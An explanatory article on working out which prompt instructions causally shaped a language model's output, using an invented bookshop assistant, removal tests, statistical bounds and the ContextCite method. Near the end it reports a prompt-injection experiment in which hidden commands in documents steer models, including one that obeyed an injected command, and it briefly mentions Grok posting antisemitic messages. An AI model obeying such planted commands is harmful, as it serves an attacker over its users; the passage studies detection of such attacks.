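# Which Instruction Produced the Output? Causal Attribution of Language Model Behaviour to Instructions

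## What are we asking when we ask which instruction produced an output?

Causal attribution of language model behaviour to instructions means trying to find out which of the instructions in a model's input made a difference to a particular thing it wrote or did. A language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Companies that build assistants on such models steer them largely by writing instructions in ordinary language, and an assistant usually works under many of these at once. Only some of them affect a given reply. The reply can agree with all of them, including those that had no effect on it, so comparing the reply with the instructions does not show which ones made a difference.

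### The prompt and the reply

The prompt is all the text the model receives before it starts to write. In a commercial product, it usually has two main parts, the system prompt and the user message. The business that runs the product writes the system prompt, which comes first. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) describes it as a block of instructions that sets such things as the model's persona, safety constraints, output format or field of expertise. The customer then types the user message.

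Companies label these parts differently. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, only OpenAI writes "system" messages, and a shop that builds on its models writes "developer" messages. In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the equivalent document for Claude models, the shop is an "operator" and typically gives its instructions in the system prompt. We call the shop's instructions system instructions, whichever company made the model. An instruction is any separable piece of the prompt that tells the model what to do or how to do it.

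The model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, write the step as

$$y_i \sim p(\cdot \mid x_1, \dots, x_n, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

where the $x$'s are the tokens of the prompt and the $y$'s are the tokens of the reply so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens gives the probability of the whole reply $Y$ given the whole prompt $X$:

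$$p(Y \mid X) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

This calculation yields probabilities, but it doesn't show which instructions are responsible for them or for any particular feature of the reply. The model conditions on every instruction at every step, so a rule about refunds is part of the input even while the model is choosing a greeting. The model also conditions on the reply's earlier tokens. Once the first few words are in French, they make more French likely, so an instruction that mattered a great deal at the first token may matter much less at the twentieth.

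### An invented bookshop

The following example is invented, and it will recur. A bookshop runs an assistant on its website. The system prompt contains the shop's catalogue, with prices, and six instructions:

1. Answer in French.
2. Keep replies under 40 words.
3. Never quote prices.
4. Send questions about cost to the shop's telephone line.
5. Be polite.
6. Offer a refund if the customer complains.

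A customer writes in English, "Please answer in French. Do you have Middlemarch, and what does it cost?" The reply is polite, in French and 30 words long. The customer learns that the book is in stock and gets a number to ring about the cost, but no price.

The reply satisfies every instruction on the list. It is polite, in French and under 40 words, and it includes the telephone number and omits the price. It satisfies the refund instruction trivially, because nobody complained and so there was nothing to offer. The customer's own request for French is a seventh instruction, and the reply satisfies that too.

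Suppose the owner asks why the reply was in French. Seven passes out of seven don't explain this, because the shop's rule and the customer's request would both pass even if the model had responded to only one of them. Similarly, the reply is polite, as instruction 5 requires, but the model may well be polite to everyone without that instruction. A pass shows that the output agrees with the instruction, but not whether the output would have been different without it.

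### What a compliance check measures

This point matters because compliance is the usual way of judging instructions. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) formalises the standard procedure. The evaluator joins a task $x$ and a set of constraints $C = \{c_1, \dots, c_k\}$ into one prompt, collects the model's output $M(x \oplus C)$, and counts a success if the output satisfies every constraint in $C$. Learning whether $c_3$ mattered also requires the model's output without $c_3$, $M(x \oplus (C \setminus \{c_3\}))$, which the procedure never computes. The same paper does compare outputs with and without the constraints, but it does so to test whether adding constraints makes the model worse at the task.

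Compliance checks have the advantage that code can often carry them out. IFEval, a benchmark that *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes, covers 25 types of instruction in 541 prompts, all of them verifiable by program. If the limit is 400 words, for example, a word counter can check whether a reply complies. For the bookshop's reply, the counter would return 30 whether instruction 2 had cut the reply down from 90 words or the model always answers a question about one book in two sentences.

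*The Compliance Gap* adds a different limit, which applies to instructions about process, such as an instruction to read each file individually. The finished text may look the same whether or not the model obeyed such an instruction, so the text cannot establish that the model complied, let alone that the instruction influenced it.

The gap matters to users as well as benchmark builders. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) examines whether models correctly report that a user's suggestion affected their answer. Users can already see whether the answer agrees with the suggestion, so the model's report is useful only if it reveals whether the answer depended on the suggestion.

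### Asking for a cause

The question "Which instruction produced the output?" is too coarse, because an output has many features and almost any change to the prompt might alter a word somewhere. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) instead ask about one characteristic at a time, such as what in the prompt led the model to produce text that is toxic or politically slanted. The feature under investigation is the target property. The bookshop's reply has at least five possible target properties: its language, its length, its politeness, the telephone number and the missing price. There is no reason to expect the same instruction to account for all of them.

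The most useful starting point for defining what it means to account for a property is the philosopher David Lewis's idea that a cause is "something that makes a difference" to what happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out his definition and his later version for processes that involve chance, which is the version that applies to language models. On that version, an event depends causally on an earlier one if its chance of occurring would have been much lower without the earlier one. If the event is "the reply contains no price" and the earlier one is "the prompt contained instruction 3", the question has a definite meaning: how probable was a reply without a price, and how probable would it have been if the owner had left out instruction 3?

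An instruction is a difference-maker for a target property if removing or altering it, alone or with others, would have changed that property. An instruction that was present but played no part in producing the property is idle, however well the output complies with it. The definition includes "alone or with others" because Lewis himself held that something can be a cause even when the effect does not depend on it directly. A backup may have been ready to bring about the same effect, and prompts contain many backups.

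Lewis's definition concerns actual causation, meaning what caused one event on one occasion. The owner might also want to know whether instruction 3 generally keeps prices out of replies. The answers can differ. An instruction that usually affects replies may have had no effect on this one, perhaps because the customer's message would have kept prices out anyway.

Three kinds of experiment supply the missing comparison:

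- In a removal test, the experimenter deletes one instruction, keeps the rest, and sees whether the target property changes: with "never quote prices" gone, does a price appear?
- In an isolation test, the experimenter keeps one instruction, deletes its rivals, and sees whether the property still appears: if the shop's rule is the only request for French, is the reply still in French?
- In a substitution test, the experimenter changes what an instruction asks for and sees whether the output follows: if both requests for French become requests for German, does the reply arrive in German?

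*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) contains a simple removal test. The prompt is an arithmetic problem about how many hours two people will need to assemble a 360-piece jigsaw together. The model answers 1 in all five runs. The researchers then remove one component of the prompt at a time and draw five more answers for each removal. Without the requirement to convert units, the model usually answers 60, which is the right number of minutes, so the "1" depended on that requirement. The researchers treat the component whose removal changes the answer most often as the one that most affects it.

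Substituting one instruction for another can help distinguish a model that is following the instruction from one that is doing the usual task by default. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gives a model the same input under two instructions, one that asks for the task in its normal form and one that sets a different objective. A correct answer under the normal instruction is little evidence that the instruction produced it, since the model might have given that answer anyway. Under the altered instruction, following the instruction and doing the usual task lead to different answers, so a model that still gives the ordinary correct answer has ignored the instruction.

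### Support, authority and training

Besides the question of compliance, people mistake three others for the causal one, partly because researchers use the word "attribution" for more than one of them.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates corroborative attribution, the search for sources that support a claim, from contributive attribution, the search for whatever influenced the model to produce the output. The bookshop's catalogue lists *Middlemarch* as in stock, and that line supports the reply. The model may still not have used it, since it would have written the same sentence if it had guessed that a bookshop stocks a famous Victorian novel. A passage can also influence an output without supporting it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that misreads a fact in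 its context and writes something false. A search for support may find nothing in the context that backs the statement, whereas a search for causes should find the misread passage. With instructions, the two kinds of attribution hardly overlap. "Never quote prices" is not evidence for any statement about any book, though it may be the whole reason a price is missing.

Whether an instruction was authorised and whether it influenced the output are separate questions that need separate evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules about whose instructions should prevail, and under both sets of rules a command in a document does not bind the model merely by being there. If somebody had slipped "recommend the hardback" into the catalogue file, the line would have had no authority but might still have shaped the reply. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that, across eight models,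 system instructions did not always prevail over conflicting user instructions.

In Worledge and colleagues' framework, contributive attribution originally concerned training data, and its methods score training examples by their influence on an output. Training is part of the full causal explanation, since no instruction would have any effect without it, but when we ask about instructions we hold the trained model fixed and vary the prompt. Both inquiries involve the model's default behaviour, which Anthropic describes as how Claude behaves "absent other instructions". A test of one instruction needs a slightly narrower definition, in which the default is what the model does when that instruction and any equivalent to it are absent. If the bookshop's model is polite by default, its training explains its politeness, and instruction 5 may have no effect.

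### What hangs on the answer

The most ordinary use is debugging. Suppose the owner now wants customers to see prices. Two of her six instructions, numbers 3 and 4, bear on questions about price, and she needs to know which to edit. With six lines she can experiment until something works, but trial and error gets slow as prompts grow, and a careless deletion can disturb a behaviour she wanted to keep. Goethals and colleagues suggest that their explanations could make it quicker to revise a prompt to suppress an unwanted characteristic. There is some evidence that knowing what a model used helps in practice. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the parts of the context that their method scored as most relevant, had the model answer again, and found better performance on several question-answering benchmarks. Those contexts held information rather than instructions, so the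 result is encouraging but indirect evidence for prompts like the bookshop's.

Responsibility is harder to assign. The customer sees her own message and the reply. OpenAI notes that users may not be aware of the messages a developer has added, so she might reasonably conclude that the assistant does not have the book's price. But the price was in the prompt, and if an instruction kept it out of the reply, the omission was the shop's decision. Under Anthropic's rules, operators who accept its usage policies take on responsibility for appropriate use on their own platforms, which gives this view some support.

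The law may come to require such explanations for higher-stakes decisions. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them and rest on the output of a high-risk AI system. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision. Goethals and colleagues presume, plausibly, that this would include why the system produced an output with the characteristic in question.

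The question also arises when a model behaves badly. OpenAI's *Model Spec* separates harm that a model does by following a harmful instruction from harm that arises because the model pursued the wrong objective or made a mistake in carrying out the task. The two can look identical from outside. If the bookshop's assistant insults a customer, the owner may have told it to mock people who ask about prices, or the model may be prone to insults whatever the prompt contains. The owner can fix the first problem by deleting a line from the prompt, but the company that trained the model has to fix the second. xAI faced this question publicly in July 2025, after its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages.

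The instruction and the model can both be responsible. If the insults begin when the owner adds "be witty" and stop when she takes it out, the instruction is a difference-maker, and she is right to remove it. Most people would still fault a model that turns abusive in response to such a mild request. A removal test can't show how much of the behaviour is specific to this model, because it varies only the prompt. To find out, she would have to run the same prompt, including "be witty", on a different model.

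## What counts as a different output when the same prompt can give different answers?

Suppose the bookshop owner deletes instruction 6, the one about refunds, sends the customer's question again, and gets a reply in different words. She can't conclude that the refund instruction shaped the first reply, because the original prompt would probably have produced different words the second time too. The software draws every token at random, so each prompt has a range of possible replies. A removal test therefore has to compare the range of replies with the instruction to the range without it, and rule out chance as the explanation for any difference. The result also depends on which feature of the replies she compares and what she replaces the instruction with.

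### Wording, probability and target property

If the outcome is the exact wording, almost every instruction makes a difference, since almost any edit to the prompt shifts the probability of some token. An owner who can see the model's probabilities can measure that shift without drawing new replies. She takes the original reply $Y$ and compares its log-probability under the full prompt $X$ with its log-probability once instruction $c$ is gone:

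$$\log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \setminus c)$$

Suppose the reply's log-probability is −22 under the full prompt, −23 without the refund instruction, and −41 without instruction 4, which sends questions about cost to the telephone line. Deleting the refund instruction makes the reply about 2.7 times less likely. Deleting instruction 4 makes it about 180 million times less likely, mostly because the model has no other source for the digits of the telephone number.

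A large drop shows that this wording depended on the instruction, but the wording may matter little to the owner. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which make the same recommendation but can have different probabilities. The calculation also keeps the original reply's earlier tokens in place, so if she deleted both requests for French, most of the drop would fall on the first few tokens.

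Comparing outputs by a target property avoids these problems, but the verdict then depends on which property is chosen. The telephone number appears only in instruction 4, so deleting that instruction removes it from the replies. The price could be missing because instruction 3 forbids prices or because instruction 4 sends the customer to the telephone, so it stays missing if the owner deletes only one of them. Deleting instruction 4 can therefore change the wording, the log-probability and the telephone number while the price stays missing.

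She must also decide how to measure the property. A yes-or-no measure such as "under 40 words" treats replies of 41 and 90 words alike. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Compared to What?* about a model that answers medical questions. If its probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, its behaviour has changed, but a count of changed answers misses this because "yes" is still the more likely answer. They found measures that compare the probabilities directly to be far more sensitive. For the bookshop, the average word count would be a useful second measure alongside the yes-or-no one, which has the advantage of matching what the owner asked for.

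### What takes the instruction's place

There are several ways for a prompt to be without an instruction. For "Keep replies under 40 words", the owner could choose any of these:

| Contrast | What stands in its place | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | The effect of the instruction compared with no length limit |
| Masking | A row of underscores | The effect of its content, when the model can still detect that a line is there |
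| Neutral text | "The shop opened in 1987." | The effect of its content compared with an irrelevant line of similar length |
| Reversal | "Write at least 200 words." | How far length follows what the instruction asks for |

Masking an instruction and deleting it can give different results because, as Goethals and colleagues note, underscores signal to the model that something is hidden. The difference between deletion and reversal is usually more important. If the owner deletes "Be polite", the replies probably stay polite, because the model is polite by default. If she replaces it with "Be rude", they may well turn rude. The reversal shows that the model responds to instructions about manners, but it doesn't show that "Be polite" made the replies more polite. If she wants to know whether she can drop the line, deletion is the right contrast.

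No edit to a prompt changes only its meaning. Deleting a line, for example, also shortens the prompt and moves everything after it. Yang and colleagues call such an edit a compound treatment, because it combines the intended change with incidental changes to the text. In their main example, they gave 919 short medical cases to the model DeepSeek-R1. The model changed its answer in 14.9 per cent of cases when they changed the patient's gender, and in 14.1 per cent when they only paraphrased one sentence. Chance could easily produce a difference this small, so the 14.9 per cent figure alone is not good evidence that the model is sensitive to gender.

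Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the edit being studied with a harmless one. Their preferred baseline is a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the tokens. They also try adding an irrelevant sentence at the front, and in one analysis they rerun the unchanged prompt to see how much its answers vary. Adding a baseline can overturn a finding. An earlier study had reported that models were sensitive to patients' gender and to the style of the text, but only 5 of 120 tests remained significant after Yang and colleagues added their baseline. The method can still detect real effects, and it found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

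Equal rates don't prove that gender had no influence, because the two edits may have changed the answers to different cases, and for different reasons. But they do mean that a changed answer isn't enough to conclude that gender caused the change. Similarly, before the bookshop owner credits the length limit with an effect, she should check that rewording it as "Replies must be shorter than 40 words" leaves the lengths roughly the same.

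### The size of the effect

Suppose the owner runs the customer's question 100 times with the full prompt and 100 times without instruction 2. These counts are invented. With the instruction, 92 replies are under 40 words, and without it, 11 are. Writing $p$ for the first rate and $q$ for the second, the estimated effect is

$$p - q = 0.92 - 0.11 = 0.81$$

Another 200 runs would give slightly different counts. The usual standard error for a difference between two rates, with $n$ runs of each prompt, is

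$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{q(1-q)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{100} + \frac{0.11 \times 0.89}{100}} \approx 0.041$$

The 95 per cent interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, is about 0.73 to 0.89. The instruction has a large effect, and 100 runs of each prompt are more than enough to establish that.

The estimated effect applies only to this comparison and this question. Replacing the instruction with "Write at least 200 words" would give an effect of 0.92 if no replies were under 40 words. If the customer had asked only whether the shop was open, the model might have answered briefly anyway, and the effect might be close to zero. The interval covers only random variation between replies to this one message.

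Detecting smaller effects takes many more runs. When both rates are near one half, 100 runs of each prompt give a margin of error of about 0.14 either way, which is too wide to detect an effect of 0.10 reliably. Narrowing the margin to 0.05 takes nearly 800 runs of each prompt.

### A real change or sampling noise?

An effect of 0.81 over 200 runs is clear without a formal test. But experimenters often draw far fewer replies, as in the jigsaw experiment, which used five answers for each version of the prompt. Suppose all five replies are short with the length limit and three of five are short without it. If the limit had no effect, the ten replies would be split between the two groups at random. There are 252 ways to divide ten replies into two groups of five, and in 56 of them, or 22 per cent, the first group gets five short ones, so the evidence for an effect is weak. If none of the five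 replies without the limit had been short, only one split in 252 would have matched the result. Five runs of each version can therefore establish a complete reversal, but little else.

This is a permutation test. Rauba and colleagues extend it to cases where the experimenter has no particular property in mind and wants to know whether the replies have changed in meaning at all. Their procedure goes as follows:

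1. Draw $k$ replies from the original prompt and $k$ from the altered one.
2. Score how similar in meaning each pair of replies is, first for pairs within the original group and then for pairs that cross between the groups.
3. Measure how far apart the two collections of scores are. This number is the size of the effect.
4. Shuffle all $2k$ replies into two new groups, repeat steps 2 and 3, and do this $B$ times.

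The p-value is $(1 + m)/(1 + B)$, where $m$ is the number of shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the real one. A small value means chance would rarely produce a gap this large. Shuffling reuses replies the experimenter already has, so it needs no new calls to the model, which are usually the main cost.

A gap that is not significant doesn't prove that the instruction had no effect. As Rauba and colleagues say of their own test, such a result means only that the similarity score detected no shift in meaning. There may have been too few replies, or the score may be insensitive to the property being tested. A general measure of meaning could miss the difference between "vous" and "tu", which the owner might care about a great deal. A significant gap, in turn, may be too small to matter in practice. With 10,000 runs of each prompt, a shift from 50 to 52 per cent is statistically significant,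 but it would hardly matter to a bookshop.

Testing many instructions creates false alarms. With seven instructions and five target properties, the owner could run 35 tests. Even if no instruction had any effect, a threshold of 5 per cent would give her between one and two false alarms on average. She should therefore use a stricter threshold, or check any surprising result with new runs.

She may also want a conclusion about customers in general, in which case she needs many different messages. Yang and colleagues handle this by pairing. For each prompt $p_i$ they measure how far the outputs move under the edit of interest, $p_i'$, and subtract how far they move under the paraphrase, $p_i''$:

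$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$$

They then test whether the average $\Delta_i$ is above zero. They compare each message with itself, so questions that always produce erratic answers don't distort the result.

### From the rate to the single reply

The owner originally asked about a single reply of 30 words. The two rates don't show whether instruction 2 made that reply short. Eleven replies in 100 were short without the instruction, so this one might have been short without it too.

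She needs the probability of necessity, which Tian and Pearl (2013) define in *Probabilities of Causation* as the probability that an event would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. Here it is the probability that the reply would have been long without the limit, given that the limit was there and the reply was short. Rerunning the prompt can't measure this directly, because each run either includes the limit or lacks it, but the two rates do bound it.

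Suppose the assistant answers this customer on 100 occasions, and each occasion has one definite outcome with the instruction and one without it. The reply is short on 92 occasions with the instruction and on 11 without it. The question is how many of the 92 short replies would have been long without the instruction.

- At the lowest, all 11 occasions that are short without the instruction are among the 92. Then 92 − 11 = 81 of the short replies depended on it, and 81/92 is 0.88.
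- At the highest, as many of the 11 as possible lie outside the 92. Only 8 occasions lie outside, so at least 3 of the 11 must be among the 92. Then 89 of the short replies depended on the instruction, and 89/92 is 0.97.

So the probability of necessity is between 0.88 and 0.97. In general the bounds are

$$\frac{\max(0,\; p - q)}{p} \;\le\; \text{PN} \;\le\; \frac{\min(p,\; 1 - q)}{p}$$

The bounds hold only if nothing else that affects length differs between the two sets of runs. The owner can arrange this because she decides which runs include the instruction. The bounds also depend on the two rates being exact. The true rate without the instruction could be 18 per cent, which is consistent with the observed 11 in 100, and the lower bound would then fall to 0.80.

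The upper bound requires 8 occasions on which the reply is long with the limit but would have been short without it, which would be odd. Tian and Pearl show that if the limit never lengthens a reply, the lower bound, 0.88, is the exact answer. This assumption, which they call monotonicity, is plausible for a length limit, but she can't verify it from the two rates.

They also note that courts have often used a doubling of risk as the test of responsibility. The test makes sense here because if the rate with the cause is more than twice the rate without it, the lower bound exceeds one half, and the cause was more likely necessary than not. The length limit raises the rate of short replies more than eightfold, so it passes easily.

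The bounds are much wider for weaker instructions. If a property appears in 60 per cent of replies with an instruction and 50 per cent without it, the bounds run from 0.17 to 0.83. If it appears in half the replies either way, they run from 0 to 1. The instruction may have had no effect on any reply, or it may have changed every one, adding the property to half and removing it from the other half.

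Even an exact probability of necessity can mislead when something else would have produced the same result. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty et al., 2026) describes a bank that rejects all women and checks credit scores only for men. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Had she been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and rejected her anyway. Neither her gender nor her credit was necessary for the rejection, but the bank rejected her for her gender and never checked her credit. The missing price may be a similar case, so a low probability of necessity for instruction 3 would not show that the instruction played no part.

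### Two readings of "what would it have said?"

Each imaginary occasion in that derivation had a definite outcome without the instruction. People disagree about whether there is a fact about what a randomly generated reply would have been without the instruction, and the question can be read in two ways.

On one reading, the owner deletes the instruction and runs the model again with a new random draw. The new reply is long with probability 0.89, so the probability of necessity is 0.89, and the original reply does not affect the calculation. On the other reading, she deletes the instruction but keeps the random draw from the original run, and considers what the model would have written.

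The second reading needs a precise account of what the draw was. Two papers from 2024 supply one by means of Gumbel-max sampling, a way of making a random choice in two separable parts. For each possible next token $v$, the software generates a random number $U_{i,v}$ from a particular bell-shaped but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution. It adds this number to the token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total:

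$$y_i = \arg\max_v \left\{ \log p(v \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}) + U_{i,v} \right\}$$

A standard theorem guarantees that each token is chosen with exactly its assigned probability. All the randomness is now in the $U$'s, so an experimenter can change the prompt, keep the $U$'s fixed, and compute the single output the model would have written.

A sampler has counterfactual stability if, with the same random numbers, it keeps its original choice unless a change in the prompt makes some other token more likely relative to that choice. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with two tokens. A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4, and the sampler picks A. The prompt then changes so that A has 0.7 and B has 0.3. A's original lead in log-probability was $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, and since the sampler picked A,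 the random numbers can't have raised B relative to A by more than that. The lead is now 0.85, so the same random numbers must produce A again.

If the change instead cuts A's probability to 0.3, the sampler still picks A in half the cases in which it first picked A, because it picks A under both prompts 30 per cent of the time and under the original prompt 60 per cent of the time. A fresh run of the changed prompt would pick A only 30 per cent of the time. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that token-level counterfactuals of this kind always raise the probability of the token that the model actually chose.

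Chatzi and colleagues' sampler records the state of its random number generator at each step. Reusing a random seed is not enough in general, because the same random numbers can be used for different tokens when the inputs differ in length. Many commercial systems also restrict sampling to the few most likely tokens, and Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that stability is then no longer guaranteed. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) start with text for which nobody recorded the random numbers, infer random numbers that could have produced it, and use them to generate the alternative. Their experiments change the model rather than the prompt, but in either case small changes in the choice of token accumulate quickly even with the same random numbers, and the two texts can end up with quite different meanings.

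Holding the random draw fixed also differs from holding the intermediate steps fixed, a distinction Urbaniak and colleagues make for random processes in general. In a Gumbel-max counterfactual, which fixes the draw, the model regenerates the whole reply token by token. The log-probability comparison keeps the original tokens and recalculates how likely each one was.

### Beckers's case for running it afresh

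Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that the fresh run is the right general reading. He starts from the view that a language model set to behave randomly is, as its makers intend it, a system that assigns probabilities to outputs. A causal model of it should therefore include probabilities rather than add hidden variables that determine every token.

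Computers are deterministic and generate pseudo-random numbers from a seed, such as the time of day, so there are hidden variables. Beckers accepts this but argues that taking it literally leads to absurd results. If the seed is the time of day, then what the model would have said to a different prompt depends on whether we imagine asking on Tuesday or Wednesday. Nobody who asks about the length limit has that in mind. Gumbel-max sampling also doesn't describe what the computer did, since it replaces the existing sampler with one that has convenient properties.

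Gumbel-max is one of many mechanisms that match the model's observable probabilities, and these mechanisms can disagree about what would have happened on a particular occasion. Beckers gives an example in which two mechanisms with the same observable probabilities put the probability of necessity at 1 and 0. Requiring stability rules out some of these mechanisms, but not all the alternatives to Gumbel-max. In another of his examples, two outputs have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 under a changed input. Stability excludes neither output, yet Gumbel-max changes their probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65.

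On his own account, the actual run shows only how the model responded to the actual prompt. Every token depends on the whole prompt, so once the prompt changes, the old draw carries no information about the new reply. The counterfactual probabilities are then simply the model's ordinary probabilities for the altered prompt:

$$P^*(Y^* = y^* \mid X = x,\, Y = y,\, X^* = x^*) = P(Y = y^* \mid X = x^*)$$

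Here $x$ and $y$ are the actual prompt and reply, and the asterisks mark the imagined ones. Anyone who can send a prompt to a model can estimate the right-hand side, including the bookshop owner, who has no access to the sampler.

Beckers treats stability as a deliberate bias towards the original output, useful for some purposes, and shows how to add it to his own framework. But he thinks it is the wrong bias for explanation, because explaining an output means looking for small changes to the prompt that produce a clearly different output, and stability makes those changes harder to find.

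However, Beckers's reading can give a positive probability of necessity to an instruction that does nothing. Suppose 60 per cent of replies open with "Bonjour" whether or not the refund instruction is present, and this reply did. A fresh run without the instruction would lack "Bonjour" 40 per cent of the time, so the probability of necessity is 0.40. With the draw held fixed and all the probabilities unchanged, the model would have written the same reply and the figure would be zero, which seems the better answer. Beckers's reading can be corrected by subtracting the rate at which fresh runs of the unaltered prompt also lack the property. For "Bonjour" that gives 0.40 − 0.40 = 0. For the length limit it gives 0.89 − 0.08 = 0.81, which is the effect size again.

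For an instruction as strong as the length limit, it hardly matters which reading the owner chooses. If the choice between short and long were a single draw, the Gumbel-max method would give 0.88, against 0.89 for the fresh run. The Tian-Pearl bounds contain both values because they allow for every way of matching outcomes with the instruction to outcomes without it. For the weaker instruction, which raises a rate from 50 to 60 per cent, the Gumbel-max method gives 0.17 and the fresh run gives 0.50. That result depends mostly on the choice of reading, so she would do better to report the two rates and the bounds than to give one number for the single reply.

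## How is an instruction's effect measured by removing it?

Testing a whole prompt by removal means deleting each piece in turn, which takes many model runs when the prompt is long. Researchers have therefore developed methods that delete many pieces at once and estimate each one's effect statistically.

### Deleting one instruction at a time

The experimenter first has to decide how to divide the prompt. The bookshop's list divides easily, but many system prompts put several instructions in one sentence. If the owner had written "Reply in French, in under 40 words and without prices", deleting the sentence would give her one score for three instructions. Pieces can also be too small. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly divided contexts into sentences, but when they tried single words, the scores were worse at predicting the effects of new deletions. They suggest this may be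 because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

The owner then deletes instruction $c_i$ from the prompt $X$ and rescores the original reply. The drop in the reply's log-probability is the instruction's score. Repeating this for every instruction gives the leave-one-out scores. With $n$ instructions, she needs $n + 1$ passes through the model, one for the full prompt and one for each deletion. The shop's six instructions and the customer's request for French therefore require eight passes. Each pass takes little compute because the model scores an existing reply instead of generating a new one. If the model's provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, she has to sample new replies from each prompt and compare how often the target property appears. With 100 replies for each of the eight prompts, she needs 800 in total.

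She can also rescore part of a reply, such as the digits of the telephone number, by calculating the probability of those tokens given the prompt and the reply so far. But this can miss an instruction whose effect came earlier in the reply. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The first sentence depends on the source that gives the year of birth. The second may appear to depend on no source, because the model can work out the age from the first. If the owner rescored only the last sentence of the bookshop's reply, the French instructions would look unimportant for the same reason.

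### Deleting random subsets

For a context of 98 sentences, leave-one-out takes 98 deletions, and each of them provides information about only one sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite to learn about many sentences from each deletion. They call the pieces of the context sources, and the method goes as follows:

1. Toss a coin for each of the $d$ sources and delete those that come up tails. Record the result as a list $v$ of ones (kept) and zeros (deleted).
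2. Calculate $f(v)$, the probability of the original response given the sources that remain.
3. Repeat this $n$ times with new coin tosses.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the response's probability from the list of sources that were present.

The linear model is

$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

and each weight $w_i$ is the attribution score of source $i$. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the response, which suits a linear model better than the probability itself because it isn't confined between 0 and 1. A weight of 3 means that including the source multiplies the odds of the response by about 20, whatever else is in the context. That last condition is the method's main assumption.

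It isn't normally possible to estimate 98 weights from 32 measurements. ContextCite does it with a technique called LASSO, which chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left( g(v_j) - b - \sum_{i} w_i v_{j,i} \right)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

where $g(v_j)$ is the log-odds measured in the $j$th run. The second term penalises large weights and sets most of the unimportant ones to exactly zero. This works if few sources matter, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this was often true. They counted a source as relevant if deleting it changed the probability of a statement by a factor of at least two, and even long contexts often had only a handful. In theory the number of runs needed grows in proportion to $k \log d$, where $k$ is the number of sources that matter, so doubling the length of the context adds few runs.

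The main example in ContextCite is a response about the weather in Antarctica, with a context of 98 sentences. From 32 random deletions, ContextCite identified two sentences as mainly responsible. Deleting both lowered the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects, as the linear model requires.

Low scores can also suggest that the context had little to do with a response. When Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, summarised a news story about a fraud investigation, the top source for one sentence scored 34.3. When the same model named the party of the Australian politician Robert Askin, the top source scored 0.04, presumably because the model had learned the answer in training.

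Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores in two ways. The top-$k$ log-probability drop measures how much deleting the $k$ highest-scoring sources lowers the log-probability of the response. The linear datamodeling score measures how well the scores predict the effects of new random deletions. The prediction for each deletion is the sum of the remaining sources' scores, and the linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities.

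On three datasets of questions and news summaries, with up to 1,000 examples from each, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on attention weights, gradients or similarity of meaning. Leave-one-out always finds the single source whose deletion matters most, because it deletes each one in turn, but it needs far more passes on long contexts. Both measures test predictions about deletions, so they can't show whether deletion itself distorts the model's behaviour.

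Most of these sources contained information rather than instructions. The best evidence that the method can find instructions comes from an experiment on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in a document that the model reads. ContextCite ranked the hidden command first more than 95 per cent of the time. That figure is mostly due to the largest set of attacks, on Llama-3-8B, where it succeeded in 90 of 91 cases. The rate was 90 per cent on a smaller model, Phi-3-mini, with 20 commands that the researchers wrote by hand.

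In one of the failures, the hidden command told the model to mention 10-ball, a form of pool, in an answer about a Japanese pool player. The model obeyed, but most of its answer still came from the article, so the command was only among the top three sources. An instruction that changes a few words can get a modest score when the experimenter rescores the whole reply. The score for the words "10-ball" alone would probably have been much clearer, and the bookshop owner should score the telephone number separately for the same reason.

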